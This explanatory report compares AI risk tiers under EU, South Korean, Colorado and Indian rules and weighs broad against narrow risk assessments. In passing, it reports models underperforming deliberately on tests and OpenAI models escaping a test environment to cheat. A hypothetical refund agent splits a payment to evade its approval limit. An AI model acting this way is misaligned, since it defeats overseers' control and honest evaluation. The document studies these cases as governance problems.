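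The Code combines several kinds of evidence. Outside evaluators test the model, developers allow a safety margin, and monitoring continues after release. Apollo Research argues in a May 2026 paper that evaluators also need deeper access to a model's internal workings, because a model's behaviour is less informative when it can recognise a test. Such access helped Anthropic question the reasoning that Mythos 5 had written down, although the evidence was weak.

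Because tests can mislead, a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than its success. A model that completes the task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, have been given a poor test or have underperformed deliberately. A developer can therefore rely on a success to hold a model back much more safely than it can rely on a failure to release it.

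## How laws sort AI into risk tiers

A risk tier determines which legal duties apply to an AI system or model, and a risk assessment is often one of those duties. Legislators define tiers for whole classes of AI, usually by what the AI is used for or how much computing power was used to train it. An assessment comes later and covers one system.

Under the EU's AI Act, every tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because legislators decided in 2024 that bad hiring decisions can do people serious harm. A tool that treats men and women equally is in the same tier as one that turns down most women. Because the tool is in this tier, the Act requires a risk assessment, and the software company can record the results in a risk matrix. If the company retrains its tool and the risk in the matrix falls from high to medium, the tool stays in the high-risk tier and the company keeps all its duties.

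A company can usually work out its tier with little effort, often before it has built anything. But a broad class contains some harmless systems and leaves out some dangerous ones. Several laws therefore add a short assessment for borderline systems, which a company can use to show that its system doesn't belong in the tier.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The Act's risk levels overlap, although summaries often show them as a pyramid with four levels: prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. For example, an AI recruitment agent that chats with applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that they are talking to a machine. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

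#### Prohibited uses

The original Act bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- predicting from personality or profiling alone that somebody will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
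- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with some exceptions

A video interview tool that scored applicants on how enthusiastic they looked would probably fall under the ban on inferring emotions, and even a favourable assessment would not make it lawful.

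In 2026 the EU banned AI that produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the bans cover systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. One image generator can therefore be banned while another with the same abilities is not, so a provider has to assess its own safeguards to know whether it may sell the product.

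#### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside check before sale, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. Or its use may be listed in an annex to the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and worker monitoring.

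The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, check its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is using AI. Some organizations that use high-risk systems, mostly public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

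The Omnibus narrowed the product route. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

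#### The exemption a provider can claim

Some systems on the list do little that could hurt anyone. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat such a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's judgement unless somebody properly reviews the result.
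- It prepares material for a later assessment.

A program that converts applications into a common format could qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task. A ranking tool could not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. As a check, the Omnibus kept the duty to document that decision before sale and to register the system in an EU database, although the provider now has less to enter. National authorities can ask for the document. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification around the same time as the Omnibus, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

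#### Transparency duties and minimal risk

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers cases where people might not realise that AI is involved. Chatbot providers must let users know that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one.

The Act sets no tier-specific duties for most AI, such as spam filters and AI in video games, which the Act's supporters call minimal risk. Every provider and deployer still has a general duty on staff training, but the Omnibus softened it from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

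#### General-purpose models

People can use a general-purpose model to write poems, screen job applicants or look for security flaws, so its uses don't put it in a single risk tier. The Act therefore regulates the model itself. All developers of such models have documentation and copyright duties, though some of these are lighter for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, from testing to incident reporting, which the Code of Practice explains in detail.

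The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the total is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³), just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold. The two models would probably have nearly the same abilities.

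The Act has ways to correct this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model. For example, the AI Office would usually supervise a hiring tool sold by the model's developer, but a national authority would supervise one that an independent software company built on the same model.

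### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and entered into force three days later. According to its recitals, the high-risk rules were delayed because the standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their authorities.

| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the Omnibus |
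|---|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | None |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses on the list, including hiring | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
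| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |

The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns companies not to overlook the transparency duties, which took effect on schedule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

Older systems may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use. It also gives the maker of the hiring tool a reason to release it before December 2027 and then avoid changing it. Retraining the tool to remove a bias could count as a significant change, which would make all the duties apply at once.

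### South Korea's three tracks

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for generative AI, for "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas, and for "high-performance" AI, meaning the most advanced models. A system can fall under more than one set.

CSET's translation of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists ten areas for high-impact AI. They include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, student assessment and decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". The government can add areas by decree.

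Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a two-step test for whether a system is high-impact, taken from the science ministry's non-binding guidelines. The company first checks whether the system works in a listed area. If so, it assesses whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, and documents the answer before using the system. In many areas the answer depends heavily on human review. The system is usually not high-impact if someone with proper authority examines the output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if that person just approves the output without examining it.

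Companies with high-impact AI need a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users, documentation and human supervision. They must also "make efforts" to assess the AI's effects on fundamental rights, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to assess them.

A model counts as high-performance if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, it represents the state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The law counts the total operations used in training, as the EU does, although some English accounts, including Eichen's, give the threshold in operations per second. The developer must update its risk assessment every quarter, using a team independent of its development, business and marketing staff. It must also report safety incidents to the ministry within 24 hours, and the guidelines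 list loss of control as an example.

These duties had little practical effect at first. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed in January that no domestic service was high-impact and no model anywhere met all three conditions for high-performance AI. The government named fully driverless cars as a likely future case of high-impact AI.

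Enforcement is also light. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death. After that, a company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, compares this with the EU's maximum fine of €35 million for banned practices, which is about 2,000 times as much. Lee recommends higher penalties and a phased timetable instead of a longer grace period.

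The law was still in force in November 2026, but its details may change. On 6 November, the presidential AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which the Act leaves out, are to get separate legislation. Members of parliament had introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

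### Colorado's retreat from assessing discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It focused on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects that an AI system causes. The act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to protect people from this discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments as well.

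None of this took effect. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the old law was too prescriptive. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws in the state senate, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

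Colorado's new law applies to automated decision-making technology that processes personal data, produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas covered, including employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education.

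The new law therefore still covers the hiring tool but imposes different duties. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining duties mainly concern transparency, documentation and rights for the people affected. An employer could comply by telling applicants about the tool and respecting their rights under the law, without comparing how the tool treats men and women. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an applicant would have to suspect a problem before she could use it.

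The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* reported in May 2026 that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could still delay the law.

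### India's guidelines and the telecom regulator's draft

India has no law that sorts AI into tiers. Its electronics ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Some later accounts, including IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), date them to February 2026, when India hosted an international AI summit. A government summary by the Press Information Bureau says the guidelines have four parts: principles, recommendations, an action plan and practical guidance for companies and regulators.

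The guidelines group AI risks into six categories:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes and attacks on AI systems
- bias and discrimination
- transparency failures, such as not disclosing how a developer used personal data
- systemic risks, which here means disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration or political instability
- loss of control
- threats to national security

These categories describe kinds of harm and do not rank systems, so no duties follow from them. The guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI law for now, and recommend that India develop its own way of assessing risk, based on evidence of actual harm.

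On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines that would apply these ideas to telecom companies. TRAI is separate from TEC, the body behind the fairness standard. It asked for comments by 27 November, so the text is not yet binding.

Under the draft framework described in Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026), each telecom operator would classify its AI systems as high, medium or low risk. The classification would depend on the systems' importance to the network, their effect on the operator's finances and operations, and their possible effects on consumers. Each operator would also need an AI policy that covers approval before deployment, human oversight and complaints. The draft requires approval of this policy by the operator's own board, not a licence from TRAI.

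The operator would answer for an AI system's results even if another company had built it. The operator would also sort incidents into four levels of severity and report the top two, critical and high, to TRAI. This scale is separate from the risk classes because a low-risk system can still cause a serious incident. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours might expose every customer's phone number through a faulty connection to the billing system.

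### The same two cases under each set of rules

Two cases show how much the rules differ. One is the hiring tool, which scores and ranks applicants for an employer. The other is a new general-purpose model whose developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it and sells access to anyone.

| Rules | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
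| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact if it effectively decides, but usually not if a recruiter properly reviews its results | High-performance if it is also state of the art and could have widespread effects |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | High-risk | No tier for the model itself |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Within the law if it materially influences the decision | No tier for the model itself |
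| India AI Governance Guidelines | No tier, but a risk of bias and discrimination | No tier, but several risks, including malicious use and loss of control |
| TRAI's draft | Probably low or medium risk, if the draft covers it at all | No class for the model, only for each system in which an operator uses it |

The TRAI result looks odd next to the European one. A telecom operator's hiring tool does not run the network, and job applicants are not the operator's consumers, so two of the three criteria point to a low class. Under TEC's standard, the same tool could have a high risk of bias. An operator that reported "low risk" without naming the scale could badly mislead people.

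The frontier model has a tier only in the EU and South Korea, because only those two laws regulate models themselves. A somewhat smaller model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would have a tier only in the EU, because that amount is five times the European threshold but half the Korean one.

Small changes to the hiring tool affect the results even more:

| Version of the tool | EU | South Korea | Colorado from 2027 |
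|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects low scorers automatically | High-risk | Probably high-impact | Within the law |
| A recruiter reads every application and decides | High-risk | Usually not high-impact | Within the law if the ranking materially influences the recruiter |
| The employer built it for its own use | High-risk, with the employer as provider | Disputed | Within the law on the same test |
| It only puts applications into a common format | Exempt if the provider documents and registers it | Probably not high-impact | Probably outside the law |

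#### How much human review should count

The EU classifies the ranking tool by what its provider intends it to do, so the provider knows the tier before the first sale. South Korea also looks at what people do with the results. South Korea's approach is fairer to a careful employer, but it means the same product can be high-impact at one company and not at another.

It also requires somebody to judge how much the recruiter actually reviews. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter carefully reads only the 50 applications that the tool ranks highest. The recruiter decides on all 50, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 450. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar on 16 November that the criteria for such cases need to be clearer.

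With agents, the timing of the review also matters. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service pointed out that checking an agent's work after it has finished may be too late, while approving every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. The recruitment agent, for example, might need approval to send a rejection but not to sort the applications.

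#### Tools that a company builds for itself

South Korea's law applies to businesses that "provide" AI. Kang gave the example of a bank that builds its own system to assess loan applications. The bank might argue that the law does not apply because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. Applicants might then never learn that an AI system had assessed them, and would find it harder to challenge the result. An employer that builds its own hiring tool could make the same argument. Kang did not claim that the argument was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out. The EU Act already rules it out by giving the duties of a provider to a company that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service for its own use.

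### Risks that arise before anyone uses a system

Risk tiers based on how an AI system is used cannot protect people from harm that occurs before the system is put to use. For example, Claude models broke into real computer systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, and no list of uses such as hiring and lending would have covered those tests.

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models partly cover risks that arise before a model is released. A developer may have to notify the Commission while still training a model, and the Code of Practice calls for tests during development. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using models internally.

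The EU's AI Act leaves a gap for models that never reach the market. It excludes research, testing and development before release. Its recitals also treat purely internal use as outside the rules for models, unless that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A company that kept its strongest model for its own engineers could avoid the duties that apply to a weaker model it sells. The criticism of use-based tiers is right about such models, but it doesn't justify dropping those tiers, because testing a model alone cannot show how an employer will use a hiring tool built on it.

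### Computing thresholds that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years (10²⁵ ÷ 2³) and would fall below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross the threshold with models that were no longer especially advanced. The threshold also doesn't account for abilities that a model gains after training from better tools or more time to reason.

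In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the US think tank ITIF criticises the Korean law for "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight. Lee reports a similar complaint from people who want tiers based more on risk and performance.

The best defence of a computing threshold is that developers can calculate whether a model exceeds it before anybody knows what the model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but a law that relied on them alone would first have to specify who must run them, and a threshold is a way to do that. Setting it too low makes some developers carry out unnecessary assessments, while setting it too high may leave a dangerous model unassessed.

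This difference favours the EU's design. A European developer can argue that its model should be left out of the tier, and the Commission can add a smaller model that proves dangerous. South Korea's two extra conditions help only to keep out large models that don't belong in the tier. A model must meet all three conditions, so one that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train stays out however dangerous it is. A bill that Kim Sung-won and nine other members of parliament introduced on 3 August would let the state designate models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, which might close part of this gap.

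The EU's corrections still depend on officials using them. The Commission can lower the threshold, but if it takes two years to notice that it should, the threshold will stay too high in the meantime.

### Uses that nobody put on the list

Lists of high-risk AI uses reflect what legislators were worried about when they wrote them. The drafters of South Korea's law did not anticipate physical AI, such as robots that act in the real world, according to Financial News (2026). The law's list names employment and loan assessments, but Kang found it unclear whether it covers insurance premiums, automated investing or decisions about people who already have a job. The EU's list expressly includes task allocation and dismissal. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok and ten colleagues would add job placement, task allocation and personnel management to South Korea's list.

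Legislators can update a list, as the EU did with its two new bans. In January 2026 the chatbot Grok let users turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The EU had adopted a ban by July, and it took effect on 2 December. That is quick for legislation, but the AI Act still did not prohibit such tools for almost eleven months. Other laws can apply in the meantime. Lee notes that South Korea's AI Basic Act would only have required a label on the images, while a separate law on sexual violence allows up to five years in prison for making them to distribute.

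Regulators can sometimes expand the high-risk categories faster than legislators can. The European Commission can add uses within the EU's eight areas if they are at least as dangerous as those already listed, but adding a use outside those areas requires new legislation. The Korean government can add whole areas by decree.

An open-ended definition would miss fewer uses, but companies would have a harder time knowing whether it applied to them. Choi Kyoungjin, who heads the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, told Financial News that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply with the law.

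A company can assess a system that is not yet on the list. Kang reported that some Korean businesses are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but may not count as high-impact. The maker of a tool that sets insurance premiums could do the same assessment as the maker of a hiring tool, although no authority could penalise it under the AI Basic Act for a poor assessment.

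## Whether one assessment should cover every risk

A company that assesses an AI system voluntarily can choose its own list of risks, but most published lists it could use are incomplete. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere distinguish 24 types of AI risk, and the average framework they reviewed covers eight. Some people consider this a defect and want assessments to cover risks from biased refund decisions to loss of control over AI, while others think a narrow assessment is more likely to be done properly.

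### How much existing frameworks cover

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The narrowest document covered one subdomain and the broadest covered 20.

More than three quarters of the documents covered the domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That domain includes unreliable performance and decisions that nobody can explain, so a document that mentions only explainability would count even though it doesn't cover loss of control. Loss of control is spread over at least three subdomains: AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, and people handing key decisions to AI. Discrimination takes up two subdomains and privacy one.

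The average of eight is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers left out documents about a single category of risk. That rule would exclude India's telecom fairness standard. They also left out documents not in English and documents about how to carry out an assessment, so their figures describe what is on the lists, which may differ from what companies check. The figures also don't measure how serious the missing risks are.

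A related project applies the same 24 subdomains to more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents in the AGORA archive, as it stood on 23 March 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these subdomains appear in the most and the fewest documents:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
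| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Privacy is in the top five. Discrimination and the three subdomains closest to loss of control are in neither group, so these rankings do not show that lawmakers favour either over the other.

A language model classified the documents, and it tends to count a risk as covered whenever a document uses the language of governance. That may help explain why "governance failure" ranks so high. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team chose the model for its pilot by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. Most of the archive also comes from the United States, much of it federal proposals.

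Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compare eight categories of risk with 18 frameworks, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and China's TC260 framework. Their table gives these totals:

| Category | Frameworks with a close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
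| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The paper attributes the large gap in coverage between bias and agentic AI to timing. Legislators and standards bodies take years to finish a law or standard, while companies began using agents widely within about 18 months.

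However, agentic AI is an imperfect proxy for loss of control. The TC260 framework lists loss of control as a risk but has no match in the agentic AI row. Eticas, the audit firm behind the taxonomy, has a separate category that includes losing meaningful human control, but has not yet published it. Eticas's auditors made the comparisons by hand, and other auditors might disagree about which matches are close and which are weak.

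### How experts rate the same 24 risks

A risk that few frameworks mention might not matter much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe each of the 24 risks could become by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

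For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to rights, privacy or democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards, and again on the assumption that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe:

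| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers and states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. With them, every risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, still had at least a 5 percent probability.

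These numbers are high partly because of how the study defined a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after learning that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, a harm costing $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold without any single disaster. Some of the probability may therefore reflect present harms continuing.

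The ranking is also less precise than its decimals make it look. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and the group varied from risk to risk, so a gap between two risks may partly reflect who rated them. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people worried about AI may be more likely to do that. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

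The study gives a company little reason to drop a risk just because it sounds familiar or far-fetched, but better reasons to vary the list of risks by industry. The experts considered health care highly vulnerable to privacy loss and discrimination, and national security extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. They rated the information sector, which includes telecoms under the industry classification the study used, as extremely vulnerable to privacy loss and disinformation.

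### One customer-service agent under five sets of rules

Suppose a telecom company operates in India and the EU and uses an AI agent that answers customers, changes their accounts and issues refunds. A software company built the agent on another firm's general-purpose model, which is capable enough to fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk. The telecom company allows the agent to pay out up to €50 without a person's approval. In one month, four things go wrong:

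- The agent grants 900 of 1,000 valid refund requests written in English, but only 780 of 1,000 written in Hindi.
- It reveals another customer's address in six chats.
- It relies on an outdated price list and underpays 300 refunds, in equal numbers for both languages.
- It owes a customer €180 and splits the refund into four payments of €45, so nobody has to approve it.

The refund requests show an equal opportunity difference of 0.12, which the other three problems do not affect. The customer who was owed €180 received the right amount on time, but the agent had bypassed the only check on its spending.

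In the table below, "required" means an organisation must record the matter if the law applies to it or it has chosen to follow a voluntary document.

| Rules | Who keeps the record | Bias | Privacy | Data quality | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEC standard (voluntary) | Whichever company has the agent assessed | Required, for decisions that fit in a table | Outside scope | Required only as a source of bias | Outside scope |
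| NIST framework (voluntary) | Any of the three companies that adopts it | Possible but not required | Possible but not required | Possible but not required | Possible but not required |
| prEN 18228 (voluntary draft) | The software company, as provider | Required | Required | Required if it could injure people or interfere with their rights | Required on the same condition |
| AI Act, for the agent as described | Software company or telecom company, if either chooses to | Possible but not required | Possible but not required | Possible but not required | Possible but not required |
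| AI Act, if the agent also decides who is creditworthy enough to pay for a phone in instalments | Mainly the software company | Required | Required, as a risk to fundamental rights | Required | Required, through risk management and human oversight |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | The model's developer | Possible but not required, after considering it | Possible but not required, after considering it | Outside scope as a separate harm | Required, for the model |

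Ordinary customer service is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to a machine. Assessing creditworthiness is on the list, so if the telecom company gave the agent that task, most of the duties would change even though the model stayed the same. EU data protection law applies in both cases and may require a separate assessment.

All three companies could do everything required of them and still miss the split refund. Under the Code of Practice, the developer must test whether its model tends to evade oversight, but it doesn't know about the €50 limit. The telecom company set the limit, but no rule in the table requires it to check whether the agent respects it.

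### Whether a narrow standard is easier to use

TEC officials defend a standard that covers only fairness. Agarwal and colleagues contrast it with the NIST framework, which suits many kinds of AI but is general, and say their standard is practical because it is specific.

The refund example partly supports this. An assessor who follows the TEC standard has to choose a metric, set a threshold and report a number, and a gap of 0.12 is hard to ignore. An organisation can adopt the NIST framework without ever calculating the gap. But Agarwal and colleagues don't compare how assessors fared with the two documents, so they support their claim about usability with argument alone.

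Galdon Clavell and colleagues agree that broad lists often fail in practice, because an auditor cannot test a heading such as "privacy". They show how to turn such a heading into a measurement, using published results from tests of an early version of GPT-4. The tests placed people's email addresses in the model's input and checked whether it would disclose them. The model never disclosed them when simply asked, but it did in 51 percent of trials when the input included one example of such a disclosure, and in 84 percent when it included three. The auditors graded the model on its worst result, because an average of 45 percent would hide how often it disclosed addresses after only a few examples.

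This shows that a broad framework can contain specific tests, which weakens the case for covering fairness alone. The paper also matches this kind of leak to entries in seven frameworks, so one test can serve several of them. But Eticas has so far taken only parts of two categories, privacy and bias, from test to grade. A long list with only a few finished tests may give a buyer more confidence than it deserves, though the firm marks the missing tests as gaps.

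Covering more risks also leaves less time for each. A team with 48 working days and 24 risks would have two days for each. Eticas's auditors avoid this by choosing roughly 10 to 30 of their 70 subcategories for each system. The telecom company could do the same by briefly considering every risk, writing down why it set some aside, and testing the rest properly. For an agent that only announces opening hours, it could explain in one sentence why it set loss of control aside.

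### Whether future catastrophes crowd out present harms

Domino and Weedon (2026) wrote *Who Is AI Risk For?* in September, after leaders of AI companies had issued new warnings about catastrophe. They argue that debating what models might do draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people. They also argue that this debate turns risk into a technical problem, which puts AI companies and their experts in charge of it and pushes rights, accountability and remedies aside.

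One of their examples is a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. Its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on their tests. Journalists described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators considered governance outside their scope but still described several human decisions that had contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that in May one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet.

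The break-in supports Domino and Weedon's complaint about blaming the model, but it does not show that loss of control is a distraction. People at a real company had to deal with the break-in, so it was a present harm too. A good assessment of loss of control would also have examined the human decisions, as the method from systems safety engineering described earlier does. Their criticism applies most strongly to assessments that examine only the model.

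The words in a risk assessment can hide the people affected. The telecom company might record "a 12-point disparity, mitigated by retraining" and still leave 220 customers who wrote in Hindi, and 100 who wrote in English, without refunds they were owed.

#### A parliamentary committee's case for remedies

The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses on those customers. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

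Remedies are the committee's most useful addition to this debate, because an assessment can find a harm without helping anyone who suffered it. None of the documents in the table requires the telecom company to pay the missing refunds. Even in the high-risk version, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, not a refund. To get their money back, they would first have to discover that the agent had been wrong, then rely on consumer or discrimination law.

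The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are less able to prevent harm. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. This principle is sound, but it does not always make the developer responsible. The software company may be responsible for the leaked addresses, but the telecom company may be responsible for the split refund, since it set the limit and could have capped the total for each claim.

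The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It focused on three rights because of its remit, so this focus does not imply that catastrophic risks are small. It said the government had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially those to national security.

### Whether severe risks need their own methods and duties

Researchers who study loss of control have good reason to want separate methods, because they have no record of severe cases equivalent to the 2,000 refund decisions. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without such a record.

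One assessment can still use different methods. The EU's Code of Practice already combines uplift studies with tests in simulated workplaces. An assessor could also add a fairness test, as long as nobody merges the results into one score.

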